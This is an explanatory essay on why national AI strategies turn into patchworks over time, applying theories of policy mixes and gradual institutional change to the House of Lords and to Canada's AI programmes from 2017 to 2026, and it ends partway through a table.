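# Why national AI strategies turn into patchworks, and what keeps them and their safety commitments intact

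## What a national AI strategy contains and what it means for one to hold together

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets goals for artificial intelligence across several ministries and names the means of reaching them, such as research grants, training places, computing centres, technical standards and laws. Governments give these documents many titles ("action plan", "policy framework"), so counting them requires a stricter rule than going by title. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) includes only documents that are strictly about AI and cover an entire country. That excludes digital strategies with a chapter on AI and plans for one part of the state, such as the AI strategy of Canada's defence department.

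### The spread since 2017

In March 2017, Canada's federal budget proposed 125 million Canadian dollars for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, to be run by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR). Department of Finance Canada's *Growing Canada's Advantage in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a plan to support research chairs and graduate training, and to get the country's main AI centres in Toronto–Waterloo, Montréal and Edmonton to work together. South Korea had issued a strategy for a single sector a year earlier, but Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, counts Canada's as the first comprehensive one. "Comprehensive" overstates its scope, because the announcement concerns scientists, students and companies looking for a place to invest, and contains nothing on testing or regulation.

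China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin report that 49 countries had a strategy at the end of 2020 and 68 at the end of 2022. Their own search of 205 states found 95 published strategies by the end of 2025, 30 in progress and five that governments had called for. Other counts are lower, mostly because the definitions differ. *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article in the Singapore civil service journal ETHOS, gives "more than 60" for January 2025.

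These documents vary a good deal in their goals and in how serious they are. ETHOS lists China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, Germany's wish to make "AI made in Germany" a mark of quality, and the Nordic countries' bid to lead in AI ethics. Radu distinguishes general guiding papers from plans with clear priorities and funding, and a government can call either a strategy.

Most large economies have since revised their first strategy or are now doing so. Faveri and Bhasin find that the newer plans give more weight to safety, computing power and national control of data, alongside the older concern with research and growth. Canada's successor strategy, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, appeared in June 2026 with six pillars and five priority sectors. It covers, among much else, privacy law, online safety, a supercomputer, school lessons, a certification scheme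 and help for small firms. The 2017 programme had so few parts that they could hardly conflict, but a strategy like the 2026 one has dozens, and they may not all fit together.

### Ends and means at three levels

To explain what it means for a strategy to hold together, we first need to identify its parts. *Patching vs Packaging in Policy Formulation* (Howlett and Rayner, 2013) divides any policy into ends and means, then divides each by how abstract it is. In its forest and land examples, a government's goal may be environmental protection, its objective to save a stretch of wilderness, and its setting the width of the strip beside a stream that loggers must leave alone. The means are a general preference for compulsion or persuasion (the instrument logic), a type of tool such as a tax incentive or a public enterprise (the mechanism), and a way of using that tool, such as the size of a subsidy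 (the calibration).

The table below applies the same six components to AI. One column covers the use of AI by business and the other covers safety. Nearly all the examples come from Canada's 2026 strategy.

| Component | What it settles | Business use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The general aim | Shared prosperity | Public trust in AI |
| Objective | What the policy formally sets out to do | More firms using AI | Canadians know which AI systems are safe to use |
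| Setting | The specific requirement | 60 percent of businesses by 2034, up from 12 percent | None given; an invented one: a test before release for every model above a certain size |
| Instrument logic | The preferred way of governing | Help firms, do not oblige them | Inform and certify; legislate on privacy and online harm |
| Mechanism | The type of tool | A programme of publicly funded AI "missions" | An AI safety institute; a certification programme |
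| Calibration | How the government uses the tool | C$200 million to start, for health | C$50 million to expand the institute |

Three of these cells were hard to fill. Governments rarely write down their instrument logic, so those entries are inferred from the actions that Canada lists. The safety setting is invented, because the actions on safe AI include model evaluations but set no threshold for which models the institute must evaluate, or when. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) describes the whole document as "light on timelines and details".

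Canada is no exception. Faveri and Bhasin merged goals and objectives into one category when coding, partly because they expected strategy documents to contain little operational detail. Radu, who compared twelve strategies from 2017 to 2019, found that governments deliberately left open which public or private body would perform which function. The typical strategy therefore fills in the top levels of Howlett and Rayner's scheme but leaves the bottom ones sparse, and officials supply the rest later through budgets, guidance and contracts. This matters for safety because two successive governments could both keep "trust" as the goal and the institute as the mechanism and still run quite different policies, with one testing every powerful model and the other testing only the models that companies choose to submit.

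National AI strategies rely on similar mechanisms. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) reports research funding in 95 percent of the strategies in its sample, regulatory frameworks in 75 percent, standardisation in 60 percent, direct investment in AI companies in 55 percent and tax incentives in 40 percent. At least 70 percent therefore combine research funding with regulation, so they promote AI and restrain it at the same time. Doing both is reasonable, but the measures can easily conflict.

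### Coherence, consistency and congruence

A policy mix is the set of all goals and instruments in force on a subject at one time. An instrument is any means a government uses to reach a goal, such as a grant, a law, an agency, or a standard. Howlett and Rayner judge a mix by three criteria, each concerning a different relation between its parts.

*Coherence* means that a government can pursue its goals together without contradiction. *Consistency* means that its instruments reinforce rather than undermine each other. *Congruence* means that the instruments serve the stated goals. A strategy can fail any one of these tests while passing the others, as three invented countries show.

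The first country wants ten times as much computing power within three years, without its data centres using more electricity than they do today. It pays for efficient chips and requires data centres to publish their electricity use. Both measures help with both goals, and they help each other, since the published figures show where efficient chips would save most. But if the best new chips need a third of the electricity for the same work, ten times the computing will take more than three times the power. In that case the plan lacks coherence, because no choice of instruments can meet both goals.

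The second country's only goal is to have fewer serious AI accidents. One ministry sets up a scheme for companies to report near misses confidentially, so that others can learn from them. Another ministry fines companies for unsafe practices and has the right to read the reports. Either measure might well work alone, but when both are in place companies learn to report nothing. This is a failure of consistency.

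The third country has promised to keep dangerous models away from the public. It funds doctoral places in machine learning and gives a tax credit to firms that hire the graduates. The two instruments work well together, but neither has much to do with dangerous models. The strategy lacks congruence, which is perhaps the easiest of the three qualities to overlook, because every programme runs smoothly and satisfies the people who use it.

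When people simply call a strategy coherent, they usually mean that it passes all three tests, and "a coherent strategy" has that meaning from here on.

### A patchwork is more than a large number of parts

A mismatch between the number of tools and the number of goals does not by itself show that a policy is disordered. In 1952 the economist Jan Tinbergen proposed that a policy should have about as many tools as goals, but Howlett and Rayner point out that he saw no guarantee the numbers would match and expected complicated policies to use mixtures of tools. Later writers who applied the rule tended to forget these caveats.

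Whether policy tools work together depends on how they affect the people they target. Howlett and Rayner cite research on pairs that work well, such as a regulation that forbids harmful conduct and a payment that rewards desirable conduct. They also cite research on pairs that clash, such as strict command-and-control rules for firms whose voluntary cooperation the government also wants. Some duplication is wasteful, but some is useful because a second tool may still achieve the goal if the first fails.

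The number of instruments therefore doesn't determine whether a strategy holds together. Canada's plan to pay for technical standards, a certification programme and a safety institute could fit together very well, because the standards would specify what to test for, the institute would develop the tests, and the certificate would show buyers the result. A patchwork here means a policy mix whose parts fail at least one of the three tests. Howlett and Rayner compare such mixes to a palimpsest, a parchment on which scribes have written over earlier text without fully erasing it.

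The tests are harder to apply because the strategy document is only one part of the policy mix. Canada, for example, also has an AI strategy for its federal public service, a directive on automated decisions in government departments, and a defence industrial strategy that deals with AI throughout. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that national security is a goal in only 15 of the 74 strategies they coded partly because governments may well cover it elsewhere. A strategy can therefore read as an orderly plan while the policies around it conflict, or be vague while the country's laws and agencies work well together. Strategies take much less work to study than whole policy mixes, but these mismatches limit what one can conclude from the texts alone.

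### The forms of a safety commitment

Some parts of a national AI strategy are safety commitments, in which a government undertakes to find or reduce serious risks from AI, for example by testing models or requiring developers to report incidents. Governments make these commitments in several legal forms, and the form determines who can undo them.

| Form | Example | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|
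| Strategy text | A paragraph promising to evaluate powerful models | The cabinet of the day, by publishing a new strategy or ignoring the old one |
| Voluntary agreement | A developer agrees to let a public laboratory test a model before release | Either side, usually without legal penalty |
| Executive order | A president tells ministries to test AI systems before buying them | The next president, with another order; a court, if the order exceeds the president's powers |
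| Budget line | Three years of money for safety research | The legislature, by not renewing it; often the finance ministry before that, by leaving it out of the draft budget |
| Agency | An institute that evaluates models | The minister, if a ministerial decision created it; the legislature, if a statute did |
| Statute | A legal duty to report serious incidents | The legislature, with a new law; in many countries a court can also strike it down |
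| Treaty | States promise each other to keep certain safeguards | The state itself, by withdrawing on the treaty's terms; whether parliament must agree depends on the constitution |

The table shows which powers governments legally have, not how often they use them. A single commitment can also take several forms. Canada's promise of "transparent evaluations of AI models" is a sentence in a strategy, backed by C$50 million and an institute. A later cabinet could let the money run out without deleting the sentence or closing the institute. Having several forms sometimes makes a commitment safer, because opponents have more to dismantle. In other cases each form depends on the others, so the commitment is only as secure as its weakest form.

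A country can sign a treaty without yet being bound by it, so the terms are worth reading before relying on one, even though a treaty looks like the most solid entry in the table. The main treaty on AI is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states devoted to human rights, opened for signature in September 2024. By October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only the European Union had ratified it, in May 2026, and the list showed no date of entry into force for any signatory, so the treaty did not yet bind the other twenty.

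The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) excludes national defence and does not require states to apply its rules to AI activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It therefore offers little support to a government that wants to require developers to test dangerous models before release. Each state declares how it will address the risks created by private companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it may amend that declaration at any time. A new government could thus choose a weaker approach to companies without leaving the treaty, although it would still have to address the risks.

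A commitment is therefore durable if it still has its intended effect after the people who made it have left office. A law that nobody enforces does not meet this standard, even if it is still on the books, and neither does an institute that has nobody to test for. Two questions follow. Why do the parts of a national AI strategy stop fitting together over time, even if they fitted well enough when it was published? And which of the old government's safety commitments keep working under a new one, how do they do so, and which of them should?

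## How institutions change without being abolished

Political scientists have a theory of how rules and public bodies, without being abolished, come to do something quite different from what their founders intended. They developed it largely from studies of welfare states and labour markets. Mahoney and Thelen set out its best-known version in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010).

In this literature, an institution is a set of rules that somebody can enforce. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, also counts public policies as institutions if they contain legally enforceable rules. By that standard, most of a national AI strategy is not an institution, because nobody can enforce goals such as shared prosperity in court. The theory applies mainly to the laws and agencies that carry out the strategy, which do qualify as institutions.

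### The puzzle of slow change

Older theories explained two situations well. In one, an institution persists because people have acquired skills, privileges and contacts that would lose their value under different rules. In the other, an outside shock, such as a war or an economic crisis, leads to the rules being replaced. This approach, known as path dependence, leaves little room for change that falls between these two. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen collected studies of Germany, France, Japan and other countries whose economies had been transformed through small steps. They argue in the introduction that existing theories led scholars to understate such changes or to record them as minor adjustments.

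Mahoney and Thelen's opening example is the House of Lords, the second chamber of the British Parliament. At the start of the twentieth century, almost all its members held hereditary titles, and it could veto any bill. The Labour Party promised more than once to abolish it but never did, and three reforms changed it instead. In 1911 a Liberal government replaced its veto over most bills with a power to delay them. In 1958 a Conservative government created life peers, whose titles die with them, and so brought the first women into the chamber. The third reform, which Mahoney and Thelen date to 2000, was a Labour government's Act of November 1999. It removed 667 hereditary peers and let 92 stay, according to *House of Lords Act 1999*, a short history on Politics.co.uk.

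Ministers meant the 92 hereditary seats to be temporary, according to the trade magazine Public Sector Executive, but they lasted 26 years. The *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* ended them on 29 April 2026 by deleting the section of the 1999 Act that had made the exception. Only life peers and bishops now remain (Torrance, 2026, *Peerages and Membership of the House of Lords*). Life peers, who were added in 1958, now make up nearly the whole chamber. The government has signalled that any further reform will also come in steps, according to the New Law Journal.

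A hereditary chamber with a veto became an appointed one that can only delay legislation, and the change cannot be dated to any single year. Under a theory that allows only for stability or collapse, this change would count as stability.

### Why institutions never settle

The explanation starts from the claim that institutions distribute power and resources. A pension law determines who pays and who receives, and a legislature's procedures determine whose bills come to a vote. Under any set of rules, some people do worse than they would under another, so they have a lasting reason to want change.

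An institution therefore rests on a compromise between groups with different interests, and the compromise holds only while enough of them support it. Groups can switch sides. German trade unions opposed training inside firms when it began in the late nineteenth century, but came to defend it as their ranks filled with workers who had qualified that way. Groups can also support the same rule for opposite reasons. In the United States in the 1950s, progressives supported requiring workers to contribute towards their Social Security pensions because this gave them a moral case for expanding the programme, while fiscal conservatives supported it because it limited the expansion. Such an alliance may break up as soon as one side stops getting what it wants.

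Institutions can also change the balance of power they rest on. Yang's *A theory of political divergence and gradual institutional change* presents a formal model in which coalitions of rulers, elites and commoners set redistribution policies that, over the long run, change who holds wealth and power.

The next premise is that rules are ambiguous. No rule is precise enough to cover every case, and the people who write it cannot foresee them all. A law may grant unemployment benefit to people who are "actively seeking work", but someone has to decide how many applications a week that means. Rules also depend on unwritten shared assumptions, and the people who apply them are often not the people who wrote them. When the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1964, it kept the commission weak, more or less on purpose, because the provision had nearly failed to pass.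 Officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases to court, and judges read the law so broadly that a weak statute grew into one of the world's strongest systems of affirmative action.

Mahoney and Thelen argue that ambiguity in rules is more or less permanent, because people with opposed interests keep fighting over what a rule means. Other theorists expect ambiguity to fade as governments write rules down and courts settle disputes. Much of Mahoney and Thelen's theory depends on this point, because if ambiguity did fade, old institutions would become steadily harder to change from within. Their example is a short clause of the US Constitution that lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Lawyers and judges used it to support labour rights in the 1930s and civil rights in the 1960s, and from the 1990s to limit what Congress may do.

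If these premises hold, institutions can change without a crisis or a repeal. Both the people who lose under a rule and the officials who enforce it can change how it is applied while its wording stays the same. Nobody has to intend the result, which may be a by-product of a struggle in which each side wanted something else.

### Four modes and the conditions that favour them

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change. A hypothetical law illustrates the differences. It requires developers to submit every AI model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power to a public institute for testing before release.

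*Layering* means adding new rules without removing the old ones. Parliament might keep the law but add a fast track for companies that do their own testing. School vouchers, a real example, leave neighbourhood schools formally untouched but may gradually draw away the pupils and money those schools depend on.

In *drift*, a rule stays the same while circumstances change, so its effect changes. For example, developers might learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, so that fewer models fall under a law that applies above a computing threshold. Japan's governing Liberal Democrats benefited from drift for decades because people moved to the cities and the party neglected to reallocate parliamentary seats to match. Authors disagree on whether drift has to be deliberate.

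*Conversion* means redirecting an existing rule or body to a new purpose. The institute might start using its tests mainly to certify products for export. New leaders gradually converted the YMCA from a religious mission into a community organisation.

*Displacement* means replacing one rule or body with another. For example, parliament might repeal the testing law and adopt a code of conduct instead. Displacement can happen suddenly or slowly, as when markets in China and Cuba grew up beside state-controlled arrangements and drew more and more people away from them.

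Two conditions affect which mode of change is more likely. The first is how easily defenders of the existing rule can block a change, which is easier when there are many veto points or one very powerful opponent. The second is how much discretion officials and judges have to decide what the rule means in practice.

| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto possibilities** | Layering | Drift |
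| **Weak veto possibilities** | Displacement | Conversion |

When a rule's defenders have strong veto power, reformers cannot repeal it, and they cannot easily reinterpret it to serve their own ends, because the defenders can block that too. But reformers can often add new arrangements alongside the rule. Social democrats across Europe protected public pensions from conservative governments but could not stop those governments from adding voluntary private pensions. Reformers can also wait for the rule to become less effective as the world changes, because keeping it effective takes new decisions, which its defenders cannot secure with a veto. When veto power is weak, reformers can replace a rule that leaves little room for interpretation. If the rule leaves a lot of room, they don't need to replace it, because they can use it as it stands for their own ends.

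The top right cell is the least convincing. Mahoney and Thelen argue that drift needs discretion because it exploits lax enforcement. But their own Japanese example involves a fixed allocation of seats, which leaves officials nothing to interpret. Likewise, the computing threshold in the invented law can drift because it is an exact number. Low discretion may therefore protect a rule against conversion but leave it open to drift, which is a serious concern for anyone writing numerical limits into AI law.

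The House of Lords partly fits the model. Officials have almost no discretion over who may sit in the chamber, so layering and displacement are the likely modes of change. By 1999 the Lords could only delay bills, and displacement followed, as the model predicts. Even the power to delay gave them some leverage, because the government conceded the 92 seats in a bargain with Conservative peers who could have held up its other business. The 1958 reform fits less well. The Lords had lost their veto long before, so the model points to displacement, but the Conservative government chose to add life peers because it wanted to revive the chamber, and nobody had blocked it from doing more. In 1911 the Lords still had a full veto but lost it after the government threatened to have the king create enough new peers to outvote them. Veto possibilities therefore depend partly on earlier reforms, and a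 determined majority can sometimes remove them.

### Who brings the change about

The conditions affect the outcome through people's actions. Mahoney and Thelen classify these people by whether they want to preserve the institution and whether they obey its rules.

| Agent | Wants to preserve the institution | Obeys its rules | Usual mode | Allies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurrectionaries | No | No | Displacement | Its challengers |
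| Subversives | No | Yes | Layering | Neither side |
| Symbionts | Yes | No | Drift, if parasitic | Its supporters |
| Opportunists | Depends | Depends | Conversion | Whichever side suits them |

Insurrectionaries attack an institution openly, while subversives, who also want it gone, work inside it and hide how much they want to change. Under Brazil's military government, for example, advocates of local health care took posts in the existing system and built up municipal services within it. By the time democracy returned, much of a new, decentralised system was in place.

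Symbionts are actors who benefit from an institution that others made. Parasitic symbionts weaken the institution they exploit. In Kenya, con men sold forged land documents, and politicians tolerated the fraud and later copied it, offering to protect property in return for votes. Each forgery relied on public trust in land titles and reduced that trust. Mutualistic symbionts depart from the letter of a rule to serve its purpose, which tends to strengthen the institution.

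Opportunists have no settled view of the institution and use whatever it offers. France's Socialist government passed the Auroux laws in the early 1980s to strengthen trade unions within companies. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to set up rival forms of staff representation, which left the unions weaker than before. Opportunists usually do nothing, though, which is one reason it is easier to defend an institution than to change it.

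These are roles, and the same person or organisation can play different ones in different disputes. They are also the hardest part of the theory to use. A subversive by definition behaves like a loyal supporter until it is time to act, so an observer can usually identify one only by looking back from the outcome, and may then see a plan where there was none. Agents also don't always match the mode of change the theory links them to. The ministers who added life peers to the House of Lords in 1958 used layering, but they were not subversives, because they wanted to keep the chamber.

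### What each mode does to a policy mix

Howlett and Rayner link these modes of change to the problem of policies whose parts stop fitting together. They ask how each mode affects the coherence, consistency and congruence of a policy mix.

Researchers argue that layering typically makes a policy's goals less coherent and its instruments less consistent, because new goals may contradict the old ones and new instruments may undermine the old ones. Conversion changes the goals but keeps the instruments, so the instruments mostly stay consistent with each other but may no longer fit the goals. For example, if a new government relabels existing research chairs and scholarships as safety policy, they do little for safety unless somebody changes what the professors work on.

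Howlett and Rayner say only that drift is likely to change the effect of the mix. Congruence again seems most at risk, since the goals and instruments formally stay in place while the instruments become less able to achieve the goals. Designers have the most freedom when they displace a whole mix, because an instrument that is replaced on its own still has to work with the rest of the mix.

Streeck and Thelen described a fifth mode, *exhaustion*, which Mahoney and Thelen left out. In exhaustion, unlike drift, an institution's own operation uses up what it needs to function. *Liberalization by Exhaustion*, a study of the German welfare state and vocational training, traces the decline of both to overstretched resources. The strain turned a roughly equal, consensual relationship between the state, employers and unions into an unequal one full of conflict. A testing institute could also become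 exhausted if each new law gave it more models to examine with the same staff.

Governments choose the more damaging modes for understandable reasons. Every policy instrument gathers an instrument constituency, the people and organisations that benefit from it and defend it. They may accept an addition that leaves their own programme alone, so layering is often the only change a government can get through. They may also accept conversion if they expect the new goals to win their programme new supporters. A drifting policy, by contrast, loses supporters as it moves further from its purpose, until replacing it becomes possible, so opponents can deliberately let it drift.

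One mode of change can lead to another. Layering can make conversion easier, because each addition creates new ways to connect goals to instruments. It can also end in displacement, when a minor instrument grows and draws supporters away from the older ones. Life peers roughly followed this second course between 1958 and 2026.

Howlett and Rayner, however, derive the claim that layering harms a mix partly from the definitions and partly from earlier case studies, without counting how often it happens. Layering can also repair a mix. In the invented country where companies stopped reporting near misses for fear of fines, adding a single clause that keeps the reports from the inspectors would restore consistency. Howlett notes in *Intentional and Unintentional Policy Mixes* that authors use "layering" both for the process of adding things and for the jumble that may result. In the second sense,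 layering produces a jumble by definition. To test the claim, researchers must first record what a government added and then examine separately whether the parts still fit.

### Objections to the theory

In *From metaphors to measures*, Rocco and Thurston (2013) object that research on layering, drift and conversion had produced no clear indicators for telling the three apart. Two researchers could therefore classify the same reform differently and have no way to settle who is right. Rocco and Thurston keep the concepts but propose observable indicators for several of the mechanisms, which they check against existing studies of political economy.

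Mahoney and Thelen classify institutional change by whether anyone removed the old rules, neglected them, changed their effect, or introduced new ones. Removals and introductions are easy to check in a statute book. Identifying neglect or a changed effect requires evidence of what a rule achieved before, which few governments collect.

A related complaint is that the categories overlap, and parts of the chapter support it. Mahoney and Thelen define layering as attaching new rules to old ones and thereby changing how the old ones shape behaviour, yet in their tests they classify layering as leaving the effect of the old rules unchanged. They also illustrate drift with workplace safety in the United States, where the responsible agency enforces the same laws vigorously under some presidents and weakly under others. But an agency head who decides to stop inspecting has made a choice, and conversion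 would describe it at least as well.

Some of the overlap disappears once the researcher specifies which rule or institution is being studied. The 1999 Act displaced the rule on hereditary membership, but for the House of Lords as a whole it was one partial reform among several. Some of the remaining overlap arises because one type of change can turn into another over time, as layering can turn into conversion. Drift and conversion are still hard to tell apart when officials enforce a rule less than they could. In a case study, the researcher can deal with this by describing what the officials did, but a count of how many AI strategies have drifted and how many have undergone conversion would deserve little trust, because each strategy would have to be put in one category or the other.

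Capoccia's deeper worry is that the theory makes institutions look too easy to change. Every cell of the two-by-two table contains a mode of change, so the model has no place for an institution that keeps working as designed. Even when the formal rules stay the same, the theory leads researchers to look for drift or conversion. But if powerful groups can reshape any institution as they like, it is unclear why institutions matter.

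He identifies two features that help an institution resist reform. One is that its leaders control when reform comes up for discussion, so they can wait until public interest has faded and the coalition for change has fallen apart.

The other is what he calls the institutionalisation of cultural categories, in which many connected laws and agencies sort people or actions in the same way. Reformers who reject the categories must then spend time and money persuading the public to think differently. In the United States, the division of poor people into deserving and undeserving helped defeat plans for a guaranteed annual income in the 1960s and 1970s. Judges and officials also have reason to interpret the rules in the accepted way, because they care about their reputations. Each such decision makes the next one easier to reach.

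Capoccia's main illustration is post-war Germany, where the law distinguishes legitimate political activity from activity that threatens the liberal-democratic order. This distinction shapes the rules on parties, associations, free speech and public employment. The Federal Constitutional Court defined it in 1952, and special offices report to the public on extremism. The political vetting of civil servants was fiercely controversial in the 1970s, but the basic interpretation of the rules survived. Because Germany is a single case chosen to illustrate the argument, it shows that such resistance is possible but offers little evidence of how common it is.

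Defenders of the theory can answer that the two-by-two table only covers the form a change takes. Capoccia himself offers his argument as an addition to the theory, and the two fit together well because his two features affect whether an institution changes at all, while vetoes and discretion affect how it changes. National AI strategies are recent, so courts and agencies have had little time to develop shared categories such as "high-risk model" and use them consistently. If Capoccia is right, safety commitments that depend on such terms should be easier to bend than the German rules were.

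### Classifying an event

The following steps take account of these objections. They separate what happened from why it happened, and leave the more contestable judgements until later.

1. Choose one rule, body or programme and two dates to compare. A "new strategy" usually consists of several changes, each of which needs its own label.
2. Check whether anyone removed the old rule. If another took its place, the change is displacement. If nothing did, it is plain abolition, which none of the modes covers.
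3. If the old rule is still there, check whether anyone added new rules to it or beside it. If so, the change is layering.
4. If nobody removed or added anything, compare what the rule achieved at the two dates. If there is no difference, the rule has been stable, however much people argued about it.
5. If its effect did change, look for the reason. It is drift if circumstances changed and nobody updated the rule, conversion if the people who apply it turned it to a new purpose, and exhaustion if its own demands outgrew its resources.
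6. Only now look at vetoes, discretion and motives. A researcher who labels a change "layering" because the vetoes were strong cannot then use it as evidence that strong vetoes lead to layering.
7. Finally, test the whole mix for coherence, consistency and congruence, without assuming that the label has already answered the question.

The 2026 Act on the House of Lords shows that how a change is classified depends on which institution is being examined. The Act abolished the rule that reserved 92 seats for hereditary peers, because Parliament deleted the rule and put nothing in its place. It also completed a change in the chamber's membership, the displacement of hereditary peers by life peers, which had taken 68 years.

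## Layering, or adding new programmes on top of old ones

Ministers tend to add policies to deal with one problem at a time. Each addition can be sensible on its own, and they rarely intend to create a patchwork. Canada has been adding to its AI policy for nine years, longer than almost any other country, so its case shows how layering works over a long period.

### Why adding is easier than removing

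Suppose a government funds research chairs in machine learning and finds after a few years that domestic firms hardly use the results. It could move the money to the firms. The professors, their universities and their students would then lose something they already have and would notice immediately, while most of the firms that might gain don't yet know who they are. The chairs therefore have an instrument constituency to defend them, which the alternative lacks.

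The *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy* web page of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, lists C$60 million over five years from the 2021 budget for three AI institutes to help businesses use AI. Each institute could receive up to C$20 million, while cancelling all the funding would have saved the average Canadian about C$1.50, so the institutes had much more reason to defend it than the average Canadian had to oppose it.

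So the minister keeps the chairs and announces a second programme for firms. The finance ministry has to fund it, but nobody loses a grant, and launching a programme gets better press than closing one. The new programme gets its own goal, budget and organisation. Within a few years it also has recipients who will defend it as the professors defended theirs. When the next problem comes up, the minister has two protected programmes to work around, and adds a third.

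This explanation has limits. Governments can easily add programmes only while they have money, although new rules cost little and so can pile up even when budgets are tight. A government may also keep an old programme because it works, so survival alone doesn't show whether a programme is effective or just well defended.

### How possible conflicts multiply

Each new instrument has to fit with all the existing ones. Any two instruments could conflict, and *n* instruments form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Five instruments form 10 pairs, twelve form 66, and a thirteenth adds 12 more.

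The formula counts only possible conflicts. A doctoral scholarship and a rule on labelling AI-made pictures, for example, will probably never conflict. If one pair in twenty conflicted, five instruments would produce half a conflict on average and twelve would produce about three, but nobody has measured such a rate for AI policy, and careful designers can lower it. Adding instruments certainly increases the amount of checking, though. An official who wants to know whether they are consistent has to compare ten pairs when there are five instruments and 66 when there are twelve, often across several ministries.

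### Policy accumulation and the people who carry it out

Political scientists call the long-run growth in the number of policies *policy accumulation*. *Policy Accumulation and the Democratic Responsiveness Trap* (Adam, Hurka, Knill and colleagues, 2019) traces this growth to governments adopting policies for new problems that voters raise, and keeping the old policies in force. Most people want this responsiveness from a democracy, and much of the growth is progress, such as limits on pollutants that nobody used to control. But having more policies makes public debate about them harder, and it makes evaluation harder because researchers can no longer separate the effect of one policy from the effects of others. It also gives the agencies that carry out the policies more work than they can do.

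*Bureaucratic Quality and the Gap between Implementation Burden and Administrative Capacities* (Fernández-i-Marín, Knill, Steinbacher and colleagues, 2024) examines that last problem by comparing the number of environmental and social policies awaiting implementation with the administrative capacity to implement them, in 21 wealthy democracies over more than 40 years. Governments adopted more policies than their administrations could handle, though the gap varied a good deal by country and sector. It was smaller where the ministries that wrote policies also shared responsibility for carrying them out, and where the implementing agencies could easily tell those ministries about their difficulties.

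If an office's policies double while its staff grows by a quarter, each employee has 1.6 times as many policies to handle as before. The staff then have to choose which duties to do properly, without a vote in parliament on that choice. A policy mix can therefore get worse even when none of its instruments conflict, because the same people have to run all of them. The research covers pollution and welfare, and AI policy is too young for comparable data over time, but tasks have built up in a similar way in the Canadian case.

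### Canada from 2017 to 2024

In the 2021 budget the government added a second phase to the 2017 strategy, with C$443.8 million and two new goals: business use of AI and technical standards. The industry department's page dates this phase from 2021 to 2031, but funding for its parts ends in different years. CIFAR received C$208 million over ten years, to 2030–31. The Standards Council of Canada, which coordinates the country's technical standards, received C$8.6 million to 2025–26, and the Digital Research Alliance of Canada received C$40 million to 2026–27 for researchers' computing.

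Staggered end dates make it hard to review the whole strategy at once, because some part always has years left. They also encourage extensions. When the institutes' C$60 million was about to end, the government added C$24 million for three more years as part of a C$174 million top-up in late 2024.

In June 2022, Canada's government turned to binding rules and tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA). The bill would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risk of harm, overseen by the industry minister and a commissioner in the minister's own department. It left the definition of "high-impact" to later regulations. In September 2023, while the bill was still before Parliament, the department published a voluntary code for companies that develop or manage advanced generative AI, to serve until AIDA took effect. The government prorogued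 Parliament in January 2025, which ended the session and killed all unfinished bills, including AIDA. This left the voluntary code without the law it was meant to precede.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years to study the risks of advanced AI and ways to reduce them. CIFAR, which already handled the chairs and coordinated the national institutes, took on part of its research. In December the government published the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, worth up to C$2 billion, to build data centres and a public supercomputer and to help smaller firms pay for computing. By then Canada had one strategy for research and business, another for computing, a safety institute and a voluntary code.

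### "AI for All"

On 4 June 2026 Prime Minister Mark Carney launched the current strategy, "AI for All". The law firm Baker McKenzie sees it as helping to fill the void left by AIDA, and the Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre on arts policy, describes it as an attempt to fill gaps left by both AIDA and the 2017 strategy. Governments usually layer programmes to fill gaps, which means they take the existing programmes as given and look only for what is missing between them.

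Estimates of the strategy's cost roughly agree. Swensrude (2026), in *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*, puts it at C$2.3 billion. Global Government Forum's *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty* (2026) puts it at more than C$2 billion and reports that some of the measures had already been announced. Ten of the strategy's investments with a stated price add up to C$2.36 billion, excluding money it attributes to earlier budgets and an existing loan scheme. The largest is C$700 million for smaller firms' computing, followed by C$500 million each for regional AI programmes and for a fund that can buy shares in Canadian companies. The safety institute's C$50 million is about 2 percent of the total.

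Much of this money goes to existing programmes. The Government of Canada will raise the number of CIFAR chairs from 130 to nearly 200, renew the Standards Council's AI programme and give the institutes a further C$130 million for commercial work, the third such sum in five years. The institutes began as research centres, but they will also write guides for firms in particular industries, advise them on technical questions, support company founders and help teach the public about AI. Each task suits the institutes well enough, but together the tasks are the kind of growing workload that researchers who study accumulation warn about.

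The strategy lists some 60 "key actions", which can be paired in about 1,770 ways. None of them closes an earlier programme. Under the fifth pillar, the government promises to "assess the full continuum of innovation programs" and align the existing ones better, so it has noticed the problem for entrepreneurs who must find their way through the schemes, but it set no date for the assessment. The industry department's website still presents the Pan-Canadian strategy, which has three pillars and an end date of 2031, next to the new one, which has six pillars.

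The table sets out the sequence.

| Step | Money | Responsible bodies | Goal added | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-Canadian strategy, 2017 | C$125 million | CIFAR | Research and talent | Nothing |
| Second phase, 2021 | C$443.8 million, plus C$174 million in 2024 | Industry department, CIFAR, the three institutes, Standards Council and others | Business use; standards | Nothing |
| AIDA, tabled 2022 | None of its own | Industry minister and a proposed commissioner | Binding duties for high-impact systems | Nothing; the bill died in January 2025 |
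| Voluntary code, 2023 | None of its own | Industry department; the companies that sign | Responsible conduct until AIDA applied | Nothing |
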